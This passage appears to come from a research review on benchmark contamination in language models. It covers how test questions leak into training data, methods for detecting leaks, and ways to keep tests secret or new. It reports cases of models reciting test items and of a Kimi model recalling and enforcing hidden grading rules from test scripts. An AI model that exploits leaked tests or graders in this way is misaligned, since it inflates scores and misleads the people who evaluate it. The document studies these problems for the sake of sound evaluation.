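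The most elaborate attempt to prove that an old and a new test are equivalent comes from Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*. They call their new test a "retro-holdout", meaning a holdout made after the original test became public. Their subject was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. The makers of TruthfulQA had filtered some of its questions by keeping those that a particular version of GPT-3 got wrong. That version is no longer available, so Haimes and colleagues could not repeat the step. They copied only the unfiltered questions in the "Misconceptions" category, writing them without any help from language models, and required the new set to pass four tests:

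- **Difficulty.** Models trained before TruthfulQA came out should score about the same on both sets. Three such models differed by 1.2, 1.3 and 3.3 points.
- **Machine classification.** The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to tell which set a question came from. It was right 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
- **Similarity of meaning.** A program turned each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A statistical test then checked whether the questions in the new set resembled one another about as closely as those in the old set.
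- **Human judgement.** People saw two old questions and one new one and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, when guessing would give 33.3%.

Haimes and colleagues then ran 20 models on both sets and found gaps of up to 16 points. GPT-3.5 scored 13.1 points higher on the public questions, GPT-4 11.1 points and Mistral 7B 8.5 points.

The researchers found no significant difference between the two sets of questions on any of the four tests, but a difference could still exist. The difficulty test matters most and is the least precise. For two of the three older models, the margin of error was 7 to 8 points, so the test could have missed a difference about half the size of the largest gap. The older models were also much weaker than those under study. To get useful scores from them, the researchers had to allow several answers per question and add worked examples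 to the prompt. Two sets of questions can be equally hard for a weak model that is largely guessing but differ in difficulty for a strong one.

A 16-point gap is hard to explain by difficulty alone. Haimes and colleagues conclude that developers will game tests if nobody supervises them, but their data don't establish this. The same gap could appear if a developer's crawler accidentally picked up a public web page containing the test questions.

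### Small changes to familiar tasks

Altering an existing test takes less work than writing a new one. *MaxxBench* (Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, 2026) does this with a coding benchmark called DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE has 113 tasks based on 91 open-source projects. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, so a developer could not have obtained them just by collecting code from those projects. A hand-written program checks whether the finished software behaves as it should.

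Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by demanding lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and checks to match. Many agents scored much lower on the altered versions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models on the same 89 tasks, with four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one.

| Tasks solved | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
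|---|---|---|
| Original version | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered version | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

If the attempts were independent, each drop would have a standard error of about 4 points. The true standard error is larger because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, but smaller because both versions use the same tasks. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain drops of this size. The 2.5-point difference between the two models' drops could easily be chance, so we can't conclude that one score is more inflated than the other. Kimi scores higher on both versions.

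An unfamiliar requirement could make a capable model fail even if it had never met the original task. A rule about lowercase filenames, for example, is one more instruction to follow, and it may conflict with the project's conventions or with what programmers normally do. Measuring this effect would require models that finished training before DeepSWE appeared, or a second set of tasks that had never been public, altered in the same ways. The replication used neither, and it says only that the models "may overfit to specific benchmarks".

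The drop in score on altered tasks can also overstate inflation. The replication describes separate work in which a Kimi model kept applying a hidden grading rule after researchers had edited the task to contradict it. A model that does this can fail an altered task that it would have solved if it had never seen the original, so its score on the altered version is lower than its real ability.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) shows how far scores can fall when developers deliberately make a benchmark harder. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, replaced version 1.1 of its benchmark with tasks whose reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code, and graded the work more strictly. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra from 53.3% to 42.8% and Grok 4.7 from 47.6% to 28.6%. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, dropping from third to last of the six models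 listed.

The new version is harder, so lower scores on it don't by themselves show that the old scores were inflated. But a uniform increase in difficulty doesn't explain the results either, because an increase just large enough to account for Opus's result would have left Grok at about 39%. The two sets of scores are consistent both with some models being worse at large tasks and with their old scores having been inflated.

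### Measuring the effect of rewording

These comparisons lack a control set of questions that no model can have trained on, changed in the same way as the public ones. Opoku and Banahene (2026) build an audit around this idea in *CleanScore*. They write two fresh versions of a public question, keeping its numbers, facts and answer. The public-form advantage is the model's score on the original wording minus its average score on the two fresh versions.

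Some of that advantage may come from the rewording itself, if the fresh versions are slightly less natural or clear. Opoku and Banahene describe work by Xiao and Cheng in which models with no known exposure to HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions. An auditor who attributed that whole drop to contamination would have wrongly concluded that these models had seen the test.

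To estimate the effect of rewording, Opoku and Banahene write a bank of private questions, treat one version of each as the "original" and reword it by the same procedure. A gap on these questions cannot come from earlier exposure, which makes them what statisticians call a negative control. But rewording might affect public and private questions differently. The auditor therefore assumes that the two effects differ by no more than some amount ρ, and reports how the conclusion changes as ρ grows. If the public-form advantage lies between L and U, and the gap in the private bank lies between l and u, then the part due to exposure lies between

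L − u − ρ and U − l + ρ

Suppose a model scores 2 to 8 points higher on the public wording, and the gap in the private bank is between −1 and 3 points. With ρ set at 2 points, the advantage from exposure could be anywhere from −3 to 11 points. That range includes zero, so there may be no inflation even though the public score looked clearly inflated. The interval is wide because it includes uncertainty about difficulty, which a simple comparison of two scores leaves out.

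Opoku and Banahene first tried the method on small models they had deliberately contaminated by adding half of the 120 public questions to the training data. They repeated the training ten times. In one model family, the advantage rose by 2 points compared with models trained on similar arithmetic (interval 0.6 to 3.4). In the other it rose by 4.3 points, but the results varied so much between training runs that the interval included zero. They then audited five open models on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and found no advantage that pointed to exposure. The upper limit was about 5 points or less for four of the ten combinations of model and test, and higher for the other six, but never above 21.

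This result is only weak evidence that the models were not contaminated. The study's formal rule for declaring contamination detected a planted 10-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of simulated audits. Opoku and Banahene found a more serious problem when they trained four models, each from a different family, on the original wording of 100 GSM8K questions. The models gained 25 points on that wording, but they also gained 19 points on paraphrases they had never been trained on. An audit that subtracts the paraphrase score from the original score therefore finds only 6 points of the gain. They estimate that this method missed about 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%.

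A model that has learned that the answer to a problem is 18 can give that answer however the problem is worded. On ARC-Challenge, the rewritten questions keep the same answer options, so a model can also recognise the right option from memory. Changing the numbers or writing a new problem, as in GSM1k, removes this advantage but makes it harder to keep the difficulty the same. New questions that are closer to the originals therefore control better for difficulty but miss more contamination.

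### Does the older reassurance apply to language models?

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies are evidence about adaptive overfitting, and some of the explanations still apply to that problem. A model that writes a program or a free-form answer has far more than 1,000 possible responses, so an attacker would learn almost nothing from random guessing. Multiple-choice tests with four options are much less protected.

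Modern tests are also much smaller. Researchers usually tuned their ImageNet models on 50,000 images, a hundred times the number of questions in a 500-question test. The error from the coin-tossing attack grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions, so the same number of submissions could produce ten times the error on the smaller test.

The older results are weak evidence about contamination. ImageNet's entrants mostly trained on the same published training set, and tuning a model to its scores did not put the test photographs into that set. A language model can learn the test answers directly, and then neither similar mistakes nor a large number of possible answers limits the inflation. The drops on GSM1k and TruthfulQA also differed between models, so rankings may not hold as they did on ImageNet. If one model's score is inflated by 8 points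 and another's is accurate, the first can lead by 5 points while being 3 points worse.

Rankings can mislead even when no test questions have leaked. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that one model family can seem better than another only because its developer trained it more on the kind of task in the test. They propose training every model on the same practice material before comparing them, which partly restores the shared basis for comparison that ImageNet's common training set provided. However, outsiders cannot train many closed models further.

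## How can anyone tell that test questions have entered the training data?

A lower score on new questions is only indirect evidence of contamination, because harder questions or unfamiliar wording can also lower a score. More direct evidence comes from finding the test questions in the training data, or from getting a model to write text that it would be very unlikely to produce without having trained on them. Depending on the method, a tester needs access to the training data, the probabilities that the model assigns to text, or only the model's written answers.

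### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the test questions. A program typically breaks each question into overlapping runs of words, called n-grams, and flags the question if a long run, say 13 words, also occurs in the training data. A match may be harmless if it comes only from a public passage that the question quotes, such as part of a Wikipedia article. The search can also miss questions that someone has reworded or translated. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues (2023) in which such questions went undetected and still helped models overfit to the test.

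Rewording hid a leak of test questions into the training data of Soofi S, an open model that a German consortium released in July 2026. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe the leak in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. The consortium rephrased the training questions of 25 benchmarks to make practice material. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has no training questions, but the website that hosts it labels its only file "train" by default. The consortium's program relied on that label, so rephrased GPQA test questions went into the training data in English and machine-translated German.

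The developers were tracking benchmark scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, but it rose gradually, and other scores rose by similar amounts. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose 18.3 points over the same period. Outsiders discovered the leak shortly after the release by reading the published dataset, which they could not have done with a closed model.

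According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium originally reported a 9.6-point lead on GPQA-Diamond over an Nvidia model with the same architecture. Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison, which left the ranking unchanged. The consortium now runs an n-gram search against all its tests before training, although this would probably have missed many of the rephrased questions. To address the actual cause, the developers must now also confirm from each benchmark's original publication which part is meant for training.

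### Canary strings

The makers of a benchmark can make its files easier to find in training data by giving each one a canary string, which is a unique random string. The best-known example is BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks that Google and several hundred contributors published in 2022. Its files carry a notice that benchmark data should never appear in training data, followed by a 32-character identifier. Developers can discard every document that contains the identifier without recognising the tasks. Outsiders, who can't search the data, can give a model the start of the notice and see whether it completes the identifier, which is too long to guess.

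The string offers no protection if developers don't filter for it, or if the questions circulate without it. Someone may copy a question to a forum, or a program that cleans web pages may remove the string. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training data, and it left the benchmark out of its results.

A model can also reproduce the identifier without having trained on any of the tasks, because the identifier appears in online discussions of BIG-bench and people have pasted it into unrelated documents that they want to keep out of training data. Conversely, a developer could train a model not to repeat the identifier while leaving the tasks in the data.

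### The order of the questions

A tester who can see a model's probabilities can check whether it assigns unusually high probability to the test text. But any good model can predict some text well, so the tester needs a baseline. Oren and colleagues (2023) compare the probability of the questions in their published order with their probability in other orders.

The questions in many test files have no natural order, but a model trained on such a file may have learned which question follows which. To check for this, the tester joins all the questions in their published order and records the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, then does the same for, say, 99 random orders. If the model never trained on the file, the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest probability. Singh describes this false-alarm guarantee as exact, which is rare among contamination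 tests.

One test checks whether a model gives the questions a higher probability in their published order than in shuffled orders. Its guarantee against falsely flagging a clean model holds only if the published order is arbitrary. If the makers sorted the questions by topic or from easy to hard, a clean model might also give that order a higher probability. The test also detects only questions that entered the training data in their published order, so it would miss a shuffled copy of the file or a few questions posted on a forum. Many companies do not release the probabilities the test needs.

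### Half-shown questions and repeated answers

Golchin and Surdeanu (2024) give a model the first part of a test question and compare its continuation with the real ending. This needs only the model's written output, so it works on closed models. But some endings are easy to guess. If a question begins "A train travels at 60 miles an hour for three hours. How far", many models will finish it correctly without having trained on it. Golchin and Surdeanu therefore try each fragment with and without the benchmark's name in the prompt, and check whether including the name produces a closer match.

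A model's answers can also reveal a leak. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question from a contaminated version of the model Llama 2. On leaked questions, the model kept returning to the wording it produces when it always picks the most likely next word, while its wording varied much more on other questions. A model might also repeat itself on an easy question with one obvious solution, so repetition alone is weak evidence.

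### Letting a model write past its answer

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes a method for detecting test questions without showing the model any part of them. The method applies to base models, which have been pre-trained on a huge body of text but not yet trained as assistants. A base model continues the text it receives. To test one, researchers usually give it a few solved examples and a new question, and stop it after the answer.

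In this study, the researchers let the models keep writing until they reached a length limit. The models produced more questions and answers in the same format, as base models normally do. The researchers then checked whether any of these came from the same test, excluding the current question and the solved examples.

An output counted as a match only if the model had written the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Differences in capital letters and spacing did not matter, but a paraphrase did not count. For HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that worked was not a match.

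The study covered 20 benchmarks and four base models, from DeepSeek, Tencent (Hy3), Xiaomi (MiMo) and Baidu (ERNIE). The table shows the share of questions each model recited on five of the benchmarks, and its average score on all 20.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
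| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with recited questions marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE often recited questions in the order of the test file. After answering one OpenBookQA question, it wrote 15 more, and 14 of them matched the file completely. On HumanEval, both ERNIE and MiMo reproduced a misspelling from the original, "examble". This is very hard to explain unless the test files, or copies of them, were in the training data. But we can't tell from this whether anyone put them there deliberately, because HumanEval has been public since 2021.

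Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) presents the model as a common starting point for further training and research, so other models built on it may also inherit the memorised questions.

The strict rule misses some recitation. HumanEval+ uses the HumanEval problems with more thorough tests, and its reference solutions can differ from the originals. ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems, but it reproduced both the text and the listed solution for only 6.1%.

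Even a strict rule can give a false alarm, as WinoGrande shows. The test's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and the model must decide who gets the easier cases in one sentence (Maria) and the harder cases in the other (Sarah). A model given one sentence can write the other without having trained on it. All four models matched 13% to 14% of the test, including the two that recited little else, and the study does not treat these matches as evidence of a leak.

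### What the Anti-Hack score measures

The last row of the table shows the study's Anti-Hack score, which counts every recited question as wrong and leaves the total number of questions unchanged. By this measure, ERNIE drops from first place to last. Its HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.66%, and its OpenBookQA score falls from 98.6% to 14.2%.

An Anti-Hack score can understate what a model could do without the leak, because the model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. In the running example of a 500-question mathematics test, the contaminated model scores 76% but would get 70% on new questions. If it recited all 100 leaked questions, its Anti-Hack score would be 280 out of 500, or 56%. The deduction also includes false alarms, such as the WinoGrande matches, which account for about a third of DeepSeek's 1.5-point loss.

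The study's figures also let readers calculate ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it did not recite. On GPQA-Main, it got about 76% of the 155 recited questions right and 50% of the other 293. The other three models scored 48% to 51% on the whole test, so the leak may well explain ERNIE's lead there. On GSM8K, ERNIE got 92% of the recited questions right and about 86% of the rest. On OpenBookQA, it got 71 of the 73 unrecited questions right.

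If only unrecited questions counted, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks would fall by about one point, to 84, and it would still rank first. This probably understates the inflation, because ERNIE may have memorised questions it did not recite. On HumanEval, for example, only six unrecited problems remain, and they probably leaked with the others. There is strong evidence of a leak, but the size of its effect on the average is very uncertain, and ERNIE falls to last place only if recited questions earn no credit.

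### Recalling hidden grading rules

Grading rules can leak, just as questions can. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Each task is a folder with an instruction, a computing environment and a test script that grades the result. The agent is supposed to see the instruction but not the script.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026), Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker examined Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules that appear only in the hidden test scripts, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

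*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a replication on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. A second language model checked whether the agent had stated a hidden rule that was in neither the instruction nor the output of its tools. It flagged 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 (1.6%) for Kimi K3. If both models were equally likely to do this, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 1 time in 60. The researchers also prompted each model to list the instructions it had received. The lists contained apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

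Some cases are more convincing than others. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. The model could have learned similar numbers from music textbooks, which give standard ranges for choral voices. The evidence is stronger in a task about measuring radioactivity in food. The model considered an extra correction and had a physical reason to make it, but decided against it on the grounds that its instructions ruled it out. The instructions contained no such rule, and the resulting answer passed the hidden test.

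Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that the two models share the same base and differ mainly in their later training. Moonshot trained the newer one with much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. If Maier is right, the difference in recall probably also comes from this later training. A model that practised on these tasks could learn a grading rule by trial and error without reading the test script. Many of the tasks may have been available earlier, since Terminal-Bench describes version 4.0 as an update that fixed some tasks and removed those that had become too easy.

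Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Maier. The recall experiments do not show how much lower the score would have been without exposure to the tests.

### From exposure to inflation

To measure the effect of exposure, an experimenter has to control which questions the model trains on. For *LeakScale*, Singh invented 2,048 small database and programming tasks. Each task offers four values, and the correct one depends on an arbitrary fact that the task doesn't include. A model that hasn't trained on that fact can only guess, and is right 25% of the time.

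Singh split the tasks into two halves and trained two copies each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, one copy on the facts for each half. For every task, one copy had trained on the answer and the other had not, so differences in task difficulty could not explain a gap in their accuracy. Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task.

The gain was nearly the same, 3.2 to 10.3 points, when Singh reworded the tasks. It was 2.8 to 5.6 points when he changed the names and structure of the data but kept the underlying problem. This supports the concern, raised by the audits of reworded questions, that paraphrasing can leave much of the inflation in place.

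The size of these gains does not predict the size of gains on real benchmarks. Singh repeated each fact 64 times in the training data, in two formats, but applied the added training at only 28% to 44% of its full strength. His tasks are also impossible to solve by reasoning, whereas a capable model can solve many real test questions without memorising them.

Singh also cites experiments by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who added different numbers of copies of a mathematics test to the training data of models of different sizes. Score inflation grew with the number of copies and the size of the model. Carlini and colleagues (2023) had already found that models memorise more when they are larger and when they train on the same text more often. A leak that barely affects a small model could therefore matter for a large one. But a large model also gets more questions right without a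 leak, which leaves less room for inflation.

Some researchers try to remove the effect of contamination by suppressing memorised answers as the model writes. Hou and colleagues check whether an answer is following the model's most likely wording. When it is, they lower the probability of the next expected word to that of the second most likely word, which makes the model more likely to word the answer differently.

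Hou and colleagues also criticise the usual way of judging such corrections, which is to compare the corrected model's average score with that of a clean model. Suppose a correction leaves the chance of a right answer 20 points too high on half the questions and 20 points too low on the other half. The average is then exactly right, although the correction has failed on every question. They instead compare the models question by question, which requires a clean copy of the model that outsiders rarely have.

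### Why a clean result does not prove a clean model

Each detection method looks for one kind of trace, so it can miss contamination that leaves a different one. For example, a model may have learned the answer to a test question without memorising the full question, and a check that relies on the model reciting the whole question would miss this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that a result of zero in its own test doesn't prove that the training data were clean.

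Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant or agent, can also make test questions in the training data harder to detect. Singh cites two studies from 2025 that found this effect. An assistant normally stops after its answer instead of writing more test questions, and many companies never release the base model.

A clean result is more reassuring when the detection method catches a larger share of contaminated models. Suppose half of all models are contaminated, and a method detects 30% of those and never flags a clean model. Among 100 models, it flags 15 of the 50 contaminated ones and passes the other 35 along with all 50 clean ones. A model that passes still has a 35 in 85 chance of being contaminated, or 41%, compared with 50% before the check. If the method caught 95% of contaminated models, that chance would fall to about 5%. For most closed models, nobody knows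 the detection rate, because measuring it would require similar models already known to have been trained, or not trained, on the test questions.

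## How are test questions kept secret or new?

Outsiders can rarely prove that a finished model never trained on a test, so many test makers try to prevent exposure. They can restrict who reads the questions, or write them after the models are finished. A stricter seal leaves the questions fewer ways to get into training data, but it usually costs more and gives outsiders less to check.

### Weak seals on public files

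The easiest protections stop crawlers but not people. In 2023 Jacovi and colleagues urged benchmark makers to stop publishing test data as plain text. If the makers encrypt the file and publish the password beside it, a crawler collects only scrambled characters, but a researcher can open the file in seconds. Jacovi and colleagues also recommended a licence that forbids people to distribute altered copies, and advised benchmark makers not to send questions to a closed model until its company offers a way to keep them out of training.

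These measures cost almost nothing, but they depend on cooperation. A single user who posts a decrypted copy exposes the questions to crawlers again, and the licence restrains only developers who respect it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) warns that even gated benchmarks, which limit who may download them, can end up in training data through other datasets built from them.

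Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but not train on. As a language model processes a question, it computes and stores lists of numbers. It can then answer from those numbers without the words, but training requires the words. The test maker would publish the stored numbers for one widely used model, and researchers would convert them for other models. This works only if nobody can easily turn the numbers back into text, which is hard to ensure because a model that can answer a question from the stored numbers might also be able to write the question out.

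### Public questions with hidden answers

In the ImageNet challenge, developers ran their own systems on the published test photographs and sent in the answers for scoring. This method is cheap to run and keeps the answer key off the web.

If a test's questions are public and only its answers are hidden, a developer can still write their own answer key. At ten minutes per question, one person could answer a 500-question test in about 83 hours, and a strong language model could do it much faster. Developers can also use the public questions to optimise a model for that particular test. Hiding the answers gave better protection when developers trained on a published training set and few machines could answer the test questions.

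Kaggle splits its test sets into a public part and a hidden part, which adds some protection. In many competitions, entrants can read all the questions but don't know which part each one belongs to. In others, Kaggle also hides the questions and runs the entrants' programs itself.

Entrants have sometimes found the answers without seeing the key. Sculley and colleagues describe a competition to detect artificial signals in radio telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files in order of their labels and left the timestamps unchanged, so entrants could work out the answers from them. The code that added the artificial signals also stored numbers less precisely than the original recordings did, which left a tiny statistical trace. In a competition on earthquake prediction, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data.

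The protection also fades after the competition ends. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested contained detailed information about the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets. A language model's score on an old competition is therefore poor evidence of its ability, even if the original ranking was sound. They conclude that keeping a test unseen is more important than making it exactly repeatable when it cannot be both. Others could then repeat the procedure for making the test instead of reusing its questions.

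### Reserved prompts

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how often a model gives harmful responses in twelve categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half reserved for official grades. Developers can use the practice prompts to find and fix weaknesses, but they are not supposed to see the reserved ones.

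Because the two halves are similar, a developer can learn a lot about the reserved prompts from the practice set. This is partly an advantage for a safety test, because a model that learns to handle the practice prompts may also handle similar requests from real users. But it also makes a good grade weaker evidence of how the model will handle requests unlike those in the benchmark.

The reserved prompts also reach the developer's computers if the model runs there. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college admission test. A student can remember only a few SAT questions, but an AI company receives the full text of every question its model answers. The researchers recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does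 so. They say Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards hide the questions and also reveal little about the design, so outsiders have less reason to trust the results.

### ARC-AGI's semi-private and private sets

The ARC-AGI benchmarks use two levels of secrecy. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The nonprofit ARC Prize publishes some tasks, shows a semi-private set only to the models it tests, and restricts the fully private set to a few trusted parties.

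ARC-AGI-2's public, semi-private and private evaluation sets have 120 tasks each. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models, which run on their companies' servers. Scores on the private tasks determine the competition's results. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), entrants' programs have 12 hours to solve all 120 private tasks on an isolated computer with at most four graphics processors.

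These limits exclude the strongest models from the private set. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on that set. A few months later, a system built on commercial models scored 72.9% on the semi-private set, according to its developer in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026).

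ARC Prize currently requires every company it tests to agree not to retain any of the data. It also disables web search, since a model's search terms could put a task on the web. If someone targets the hidden tasks, ARC Prize may remove the result, announce the removal and bar the offender from future tests. It still expects limited leakage over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private.

Under the policy, a commercial provider must also earn more than $10 million a month to take part, on the theory that a company with many customers needs a model that is good at more than the test. ARC Prize makes one run for each score and sets a limit of $10,000 per run. This limit does not seem to apply to ARC-AGI-3, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve runs that cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, or about $360,000 altogether.

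Sealing a test can also change what it measures. Land's system scored 76.1% on the public tasks, 3.2 points higher than on the semi-private ones. OpenAI's no-retention mode had disabled tool calling, and technical faults forced many retries. Land lists both as likely reasons for the gap, along with the difficulty of unfamiliar tasks. The gap is too small to tell these explanations apart or to rule out chance.

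### How ARC-AGI's older sets wore out

By the end of 2024, entrants had made about 10,000 submissions to ARC-AGI-1's private set, which had only 100 tasks and had not changed since 2019. ARC Prize (2024) acknowledged that this created a risk of overfitting. It also found that entrants in the first competition, in 2020, had between them solved 49 of the tasks, all using some form of brute-force search. Solving those tasks was therefore weak evidence of general reasoning from the start.

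The sets also differed in difficulty, so comparisons between them were hard to interpret. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the 2020 winning program scored 39% on the public evaluation tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones, while Claude 3.5 scored 21% and 14%. If the semi-private tasks reduced both systems' odds of success by the same factor, the 2020 program should have scored about 28% on them. The 11-point shortfall may be due to fitting the program to the public tasks, but this estimate is rough because there were only about 100 semi-private tasks.

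Keeping test questions secret did not prevent models from being optimised for a particular benchmark. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, but the model reasoned about "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the training data included a lot of ARC material. That material may have been the public tasks, so the evidence does not show that the secret ones leaked.

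*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could exploit the similarity between public and private tasks. A model would invent new tasks in the same format, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of practice tasks, some very close to the secret ones. Chollet and colleagues believe something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose, but cannot say how much it raised scores.

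ARC-AGI-3 is meant to avoid the problem by making the private tasks unlike the public ones. Its tasks are small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. Before the launch, researchers built software to help models play three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on all 25. On a variant of one game, the software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. A high score on familiar games was therefore a poor predictor of the score on unfamiliar ones.

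*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores on the 25 public games, so it claims only that the public set is saturated. Some of the tested models were released after the games became public.

A score gap between the sets is also harder to interpret when they contain different games. *ARC-AGI-3* described the private games as significantly harder than the public ones. In its current policy, ARC Prize says the semi-private games are easier than the public ones and expects higher scores on them. A reader relying on the original description would have misread a score gap in either direction.

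When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1% on its semi-private games. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features. The 99.9% score leaves almost no room to measure further progress with that harness. ARC Prize plans to release a new version about once a year, partly because secret tasks become more exposed over time.

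### Handing the system to the test's owner

Test questions are safest when they never leave the owner's computers. In NIST's face recognition tests, developers submit a compiled program, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers never receive. Truong and colleagues describe this arrangement in the 2006 test and note that NIST often keeps the photographs secret afterward. The continuing programme, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, works the same way. NIST publishes error rates and limits how often a developer may submit a new program.

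A developer can still learn from the published error rates and from knowing what kinds of photographs NIST uses. NIST has to supply the computers and find any mislabelled photographs itself, while the developers have to trust it with their software. Face recognition programs are small enough to hand over, but companies with the strongest language models usually refuse to give outsiders a copy. Secure enclaves are one attempt to work around that refusal.

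Researchers can use the same arrangement on a small scale. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark for systems that keep learning new rules, keeps its private test set off participants' computers. Its makers verify results by running participants' code themselves.

### Questions that come after the system

A developer cannot train on a question that does not exist yet. CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, has used this principle every two years since 1994. Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have measured or will soon measure, but have not published. Teams submit their predictions before the shapes become public, and independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes.

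CASP's answers cannot have entered the training data from the web because nobody had published them. Publishing them after the predictions are in does not compromise that round. But each round needs roughly a hundred new proteins, which CASP depends on laboratories to supply. Forecasting contests and newly set mathematics competitions offer similar protection if the system is finalized before the event.

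NIST used a new test set in each of three rounds of a 2024 pilot study on detecting AI-written summaries. In *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025) found that the detectors improved from round to round. Memorising an earlier test set cannot explain this, because the questions changed. But the number of outside teams fell from 11 to 8 to 6, so average performance could also have risen because weaker teams left.

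LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent mathematics competitions, scientific papers and news. A program can check the answers, so scoring new models doesn't require human judges.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, avoid questions altogether and measure how well base models predict newly published text. A model that gives high probability to each next word could be used to store the text in fewer bits, so they report a compression rate:

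compression rate = 100 × (bits needed with the model)/(8 × original size in bytes)

The test covered 80 models, using 7,000 samples of fiction, news, code and other writing from July 2026. Gemma-4-31B achieved an average rate of 6.00%, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base 8.62% (lower is better). The test has no answer key to leak, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, and it measures prediction, which is only indirectly related to solving problems.

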